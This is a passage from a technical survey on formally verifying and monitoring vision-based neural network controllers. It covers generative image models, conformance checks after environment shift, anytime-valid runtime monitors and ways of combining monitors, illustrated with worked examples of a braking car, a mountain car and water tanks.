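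*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) also computes sets of possible images from sets of states. It describes uncertainty in the image as geometric changes. Many other methods allow every pixel to change slightly, which does not match a small movement of the camera, because that can change many pixels by a large amount in a coordinated way. The paper's method gives sets that contain all reachable states, and the paper tests it on standard control problems.

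The proofs apply to the exact network and the modelled scene. A pinhole camera model of a scene made of triangles has no rain, reflections or dirt on the lens unless the engineers add them. If the real camera produces an image the model does not contain, the network may return an estimate outside the computed range.

### Image generators

Engineers who cannot write a formula for the scene can train a neural network to generate images of it. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this for the taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, which Mitra and colleagues summarise. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The trained generator takes the aircraft's state and returns a plausible camera image. Such generators usually also take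 a few random numbers that represent other differences between images, such as the light or marks on the ground.

They then joined the generator to the network that controls the aircraft. This makes verification much easier because the combined network has only a few inputs. TaxiNet takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, each consisting of 216,000 numbers, and most combinations of these numbers look like noise. The verification tool covers only images that the generator can produce. It divides the possible states into small cells, computes the range of steering commands for each, and uses the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft can reach next.

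The tool still has to follow each range through every layer of both networks. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If a unit's input range includes both positive and negative values, the tool must either examine the two cases separately or use a simpler range that contains both. Examining the cases separately is exact, but the number of cases can double with each such unit. The mountain car's perception network has 200 ReLUs in its fully connected layers alone, which allows up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰. The simpler ranges are fast to compute but include outputs that the network can never produce.

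This explains why Waite and colleagues did not include the perception network in their proof. Verisig analysed only the controller, which has two hidden layers of 16 units. According to Mitra and colleagues, nobody has scaled Verisig to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Another tool, NNV 2.0, supports them but needs a separate model of the sensor. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes traditional verification tools as too demanding for networks of realistic size. Searches for failures can handle far larger networks, with hundreds of millions of parameters, because they do not have to account for every possible image.

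Two 2024 successors to the generator method address the extra states that accumulate from step to step. Cai, Fan and Bak join several steps of the loop into one large network, so the tool need not replace the exact set with a simpler one after each step. The combined network is larger, and each calculation takes more computation. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak instead treat time as continuous and approximate the controller with linear pieces, which lets them use other reachability tools.

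All of these proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured its recall, which indicates how much of the range of plausible images it can produce. If it can reproduce 99.5% of real images and the others occur independently, about 39% of runs with 100 images contain at least one image that the proof does not cover. In practice, the missing images are likely to occur together, for example whenever the sun is low. They are also likely to be unusual, so they may have been rare in the perception network's training data, and the network may get them wrong.

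High recall is not sufficient either if it only means that every real image is close to a generated one. A small change in an image can greatly change a neural network's output, so the controller may respond differently to two nearly identical images. To rule this out, the engineers would have to prove that the network's output hardly changes within that distance of every generated image, which brings back the large number of inputs that the generator was meant to avoid.

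Mitra and colleagues describe another method, which starts with a model of perfect sensor readings, taken from physics or a simulator, and uses real data to learn the noise in actual readings. They train a generator to model blur. For faults such as laser beams that reflect off a surface and never return, they train a classifier that predicts which parts of a reading are affected. They applied the method to the mountain car and a model race car. The proof is meaningful only if the learned noise matches real conditions, and the researchers plan to add a statistical bound on how far the two may differ.

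## Checking that the verified result holds in deployment

Every bound in the previous sections holds for the conditions that produced the data. For example, if the engineers recorded all their images in clear weather, the bound covers only clear weather.

The simplified braking car from the section on model size shows how much a change in the weather can matter. It drives at 20 m/s, takes one image per second, and avoids the obstacle if it detects it in at least one of the five images between 160 and 80 m. With independent errors, the crash probability is the miss rate to the fifth power:

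| Conditions | Detection rate | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.5 | 3% |
| Light fog | 0.4 | 8% |
| Moderate fog | 0.3 | 17% |
| Dense fog | 0.2 | 33% |
| Fog that hides everything beyond 110 m | 0.5 up to 110 m, then 0 | 25% |

Suppose the engineers use clear-weather images to estimate an interval of 0.45 to 0.55 for the detection rate. From this interval they can prove that the car is safe with probability at least 0.95, but in moderate fog the true probability is 0.83. More clear-weather images would narrow the interval and raise the bound, moving it further above the true probability in fog.

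### Comparing new data with the old intervals

Engineers can look for such a change before deployment by collecting data in the new environment. Peper, Miao, Mitra and Ruchkin describe a method for this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*:

1. In the training environment, place the system in every cell of the grid, record the network's estimates, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate.
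2. Build an interval MDP from these intervals and compute the minimum probability that a run meets the requirement.
3. Record runs in the new environment and count how often the network returned each estimate in each cell.
4. Turn the counts for each cell into a Dirichlet distribution, which shows how plausible each possible set of probabilities is in view of the new data.
5. Draw many sets of probabilities from this distribution. The share that lies inside the old intervals is the cell's conformance confidence.
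6. Take the median over all cells as the score for the whole system.

The Dirichlet distribution's prior gives every possible estimate a count of one, as if the network had already returned it once. The new counts are added to the prior counts.

For a detector with only two outputs, we can calculate the conformance confidence exactly. Suppose it found the obstacle in 90 of 100 training images in one distance bin, which gives an interval of about 0.82 to 0.95. The result then depends on the new images as follows:

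| New images | Detections | Probability that the new rate is inside the old interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.13 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 60 | Almost 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.006 |

Ten images are too few to confirm that nothing has changed, even if the detection rate looks the same. A low value doesn't always mean danger. In the last row, the value is low because the detector has improved and its rate is now above the old interval.

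The prior has more influence when there are many possible estimates. In one example, Peper and colleagues have 28 observations in a cell with 11 possible estimation errors, seven of which never occurred. The prior still gives these seven a combined probability of 7/39, or about 18%.

### Results of the two experiments

The first experiment used the simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint. Peper and colleagues collected 200 estimates in each of the 576 cells. They then created new environments by adding a constant offset to the estimated position of the waypoint, and recorded 1,000 runs in each.

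| Offset | Runs that succeeded | Median conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None (four repetitions) | 100% | 0.65–0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The score perfectly separated the changed environments from the unchanged ones, but the changes were large. The agent succeeds if it gets within 2 units of the waypoint, so an offset of 2.45 makes it aim outside the target area. The researchers left out smaller offsets because they could not say with confidence whether those environments were outside the model, so the experiment provides no evidence about moderate changes.

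The right threshold is also uncertain. Peper and colleagues suggest 0.5 as one reasonable choice, but that threshold would have rejected the system in their test of different cell sizes. The score there was only 0.41 for the same cells as in the main experiment, apparently without any change in the environment.

The mountain car experiment used 100 position estimates in each of 1,008 cells, made from images with added random noise. The new data came from 50 runs with the same amount of noise, so this experiment did not test whether the score detects a change in camera images. As in the waypoint experiment, higher confidence in the training data widens the intervals, which makes the new system more likely to lie inside them but lowers the verified probability of success.

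### What the nested guarantee means

In the training environment, the agent that starts in the corner of the area succeeds with probability at least 0.69, at 95% confidence. As in the 2025 braking study, the 95% confidence is over the randomness in data collection.

The result for a new environment has the same form, but a degree of belief based on the prior and the new data replaces the 95%. Suppose engineers have verified that a car is safe with probability at least 0.95, and the new data give a probability of 0.90 that all its error rates lie inside the old intervals. The bound of 0.95 still holds if the error rates do lie inside those intervals, but otherwise the method gives no bound. If the engineers treat that second case as a certain crash, they can claim an overall safety probability of at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

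### How many intervals the correction covers

The 95% confidence for the training environment requires all the intervals in the model to be correct at once. The algorithm of Peper and colleagues divides the permitted error by the number of possible estimates, which covers the intervals within a single cell, but not by the number of cells.

The mountain-car model has 11 possible estimation errors and 1,008 cells. If each cell is allowed a 5% chance of containing a wrong interval, about 50 cells could contain one. The true number is probably lower because Clopper-Pearson intervals are conservative, but the calculation does not establish 95% confidence for the whole model. Cleaveland and colleagues included every distance bin in their correction for the 2025 braking model. Correcting across all 1,008 cells here would make the intervals about 60% wider, or require about 2.6 times as many images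 to keep them the same width.

Peper and colleagues checked that their models included every trajectory they observed. This check cannot reveal wrong probability intervals, because a model includes any trajectory whose transitions it allows, even if it gives those transitions the wrong probabilities.

The missing correction does not affect the guarantee for a new environment, because the old intervals serve there only as fixed limits. The bound holds whenever the new probabilities lie inside those limits, however the engineers chose them.

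### Why the median can hide a dangerous change

Suppose the braking car's perception table has 42 distance bins of 5 m each, and the fog hides everything beyond 110 m. The 20 bins from 110 to 210 m then have a conformance confidence near zero. If the other 22 bins each have 0.97, the median score is also 0.97 and doesn't reflect the rise in crash probability from 3% to 25%.

Peper and colleagues chose the median because the lowest value depends too much on cells with little data. In the table above, a bin with ten new images scores only 0.51 even when the detection rate is unchanged. They state their theorem for their most conservative method, not for the median.

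Even the lowest conformance confidence can be too optimistic, because the proof requires all the bins to be inside their intervals at the same time. If each of the 42 bins has a conformance confidence of 0.97, the probability that all of them conform is 0.97⁴², or about 28%. With 1,000 new images per bin and an unchanged detection rate, each confidence would be almost 1, and so would their product.

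With that much new data, it is simpler for engineers to compute new intervals and run the model checker again, which took 15 seconds for the waypoint model. This gives a bound for the new environment even if the error rates have changed. The comparison with the old intervals is more useful as an early warning, especially if engineers look at individual cells. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating future checks on the states that have the most probability in the verification.

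### Testing the model during operation

Conditions can also change after deployment, so the system needs a monitor that compares its observations with the model. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) describes monitors for interval MDPs that limit the probability of a false alarm over a whole run, however long it lasts. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every image would not provide this limit.

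The monitor tests the model by betting against it. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies this by a factor after each observation. Each factor must have an expected value of at most 1 under every set of probabilities the model allows. If the model is correct, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so a monitor that raises the alarm at 20 has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

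Take the detector with an interval of 0.82 to 0.95, and suppose the monitor bets that fog has lowered the rate to 0.6. A suitable pair of factors is

- after a miss: 0.40 / 0.18 = 2.22
- after a detection: 0.60 / 0.82 = 0.73

The expected factor is exactly 1 if the true rate is 0.82, and less than 1 for any higher rate in the interval. In clear weather, ten images with one miss reduce the wealth to 0.13. In fog, ten images with four misses raise it to 3.7, and the alarm comes after about 23 images. Reducing the false-alarm probability from 5% to 0.01% would delay the alarm only to about 70 images.

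In practice, the new detection rate is unknown in advance, so Kurečka and colleagues divide the monitor's initial wealth among 300 betting rules. The wealth held by rules that fit the new environment grows fastest and soon makes up most of the total.

How quickly the monitor detects a change also depends on what information it uses. In one test, an agent moves along a line of 13 cells. In the model, each move succeeds with probability 0.65 to 0.85. The model omits a wind that pushes the agent to the right, which makes rightward moves succeed with probability 0.95 and leftward moves with probability 0.55. The agent tries to go left 90% of the time.

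| Information the monitor uses | Average steps before the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities (for reference) | 130 |
| Predicted probabilities and the agent's position | 350 |
| Predicted probabilities only | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every transition | 2,100 |

The monitor with separate estimates has to estimate the wind's effect from scratch in every cell. The monitor that uses only predicted probabilities fails completely if the agent goes left and right equally often, because the two errors cancel. Pooling bright and dark images in one perception table can hide a problem in the same way.

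Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 combinations of models and environments, with runs of 10,000 steps. Whenever the environment matched the model, fewer than 5% of runs produced a false alarm. They measured missed changes only on runs in which a reference monitor that had the true probabilities raised the alarm. Their general-purpose monitor missed the change in 5.0% of these runs, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two earlier designs. The slowest monitor took 6.5 ms per step.

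None of these environments included learned perception, which makes monitoring harder because the monitor can count a miss only if there is evidence that an obstacle was there. Once the car has detected a stationary obstacle, it can calculate how far away the obstacle was in earlier images and count those in which it missed the obstacle. But this method can't count misses for obstacles that the car never detects, which are the most dangerous ones.

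Errors that persist from one image to the next would also trigger the alarm, even in clear weather. The alarm would be correct, because a model without memory does not represent such errors accurately.

### Looking up the danger in advance

A monitor can also estimate how likely the system is to fail soon. Cleaveland and colleagues built such monitors from the ten-step safety probabilities they computed in their 2023 water-tank study. Each monitor only has to look up the probability for the current state.

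The sensors don't measure the water levels exactly, so a Bayesian filter combines their noisy readings into a probability for each level. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.8 to a level of 20 and 0.2 to a level of 5, and the stored safety probabilities for these levels are 0.99 and 0.60 respectively. The monitor then reports 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.912. A simpler version looks up only the average level, 17, and would probably report a higher value because it does not account for the possibility that the tank is almost empty.

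Cleaveland and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 50 steps each, and a tank ran dry or overflowed in 74 of them. They compared the two monitors with one that knew the true water levels:

| Monitor | Average calibration error | Part due to overstating safety | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 0.828 |
| All possible levels | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.867 |
| True level | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.870 |

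The calibration error is the average difference between the reported probability and the share of cases that were safe. The AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a higher value to a randomly chosen safe case than to an unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The monitor that used all possible levels was the best calibrated and almost as good at telling safe from unsafe cases as the one that was given the true levels. In one run that ended in an overflow at step 42, the reported probability of safety began to fall at about step 30.

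The study does not give a single false-alarm rate, because the rate depends on the probability threshold below which the monitor raises an alarm. With a lower threshold, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures.

The proof that these monitors do not overstate safety assumes that the stored model is conservative and that the filter's probabilities are correct. Both assumptions were plausible for the tanks, whose sensor noise had a known distribution, but they are less plausible for a camera in fog. If the network misses an obstacle and the filter assigns a high probability to a clear road, the monitor looks up the wrong state and reports that the car is safe. These monitors therefore also need a check on their assumptions.

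### Combining monitors of separate assumptions

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) start with a safety proof and list the assumptions it needs, such as a limit on sensor noise or a set of permitted starting states. They build a separate monitor for each assumption and use recorded data to adjust its output, so that when the monitor reports 0.8, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. They then combine the outputs into one probability that the proof applies.

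When a proof needs two assumptions to hold, and their monitors report probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both hold is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if they fail independently. If fog causes both to fail together, the true probability can be as high as 0.8, so the product underestimates it. For two redundant sensors, only one of which has to work, assuming independence overestimates the probability if they tend to fail together. With the same probabilities, independence gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, but the true probability is only 0.9 if the second sensor fails whenever the first does.

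They tested several ways of combining two monitors on the mountain car and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. To measure overconfidence, they sorted the outputs into ten bands and took the largest amount by which a band overstated the probability of safety:

| Monitor | Mountain car, AUC | Mountain car, largest overstatement | Underwater vehicle, AUC | Underwater vehicle, largest overstatement |
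|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Second assumption only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Product, squared | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | None |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | None | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The product predicted failures better than either monitor alone and was less overconfident. Its overstatement of 0.18 is still large, since a reported safety of 0.80 could mean an actual safety of 0.62. Squaring the product lowers every output but preserves their order, so it changes the overconfidence without changing the AUC. The average performs badly because a high value can offset a low one. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5 but a product of 0.09.

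Logistic regression learns how to combine the two monitors' outputs from examples in which both ran together. Multiplying the outputs does not require such data, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

These monitors can raise an alarm when the system is in no danger, because a proof's assumptions are sufficient for safety but a system may stay safe when they are violated. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore need two further conditions to show that the combined output is close to the true probability of safety. The model must account for most safe behaviour, and violations of the assumptions must usually lead to failure. Their bound on how far the output overstates safety holds without these two conditions.

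### What the system can do after an alarm

Ruchkin and colleagues name three responses to a failed assumption: switching to a backup controller, performing a recovery manoeuvre, and asking a person for help. The backup controller must not depend on the same assumption. For example, a controller that uses the same camera may be no safer in fog.

For the braking car, slowing down may be enough. At 10 m/s, it needs only 20.8 m to stop and can take 14 images between 160 and 30 m. In moderate fog, with a detection rate of 0.3, slowing down cuts the crash probability from 17% to 0.7% if the errors are independent. In fog that hides everything beyond 110 m, the probability falls from 25% to 0.2%.

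The alarm has to come early enough for this. At 20 m/s and one image per second, the 23 images in the betting example cover 460 m, nearly three times the length of the approach. The monitor would need a higher image rate or evidence from objects that the car passed earlier. (A higher image rate helps less if successive images show the same errors.)

Engineers can also check a run after it has ended, even if the log has gaps. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, Ghosh and André simulate random trajectories, keep those that pass through every recorded range of states, and report a violation if any of these is unsafe. At the strength of evidence they suggest, 1,145 safe trajectories in a row are enough to conclude that at least 99% of the trajectories consistent with the log are safe. The simulator must represent the conditions of the actual run. If the method finds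 an unsafe trajectory, engineers still can't tell from the log alone whether the system followed it between records.
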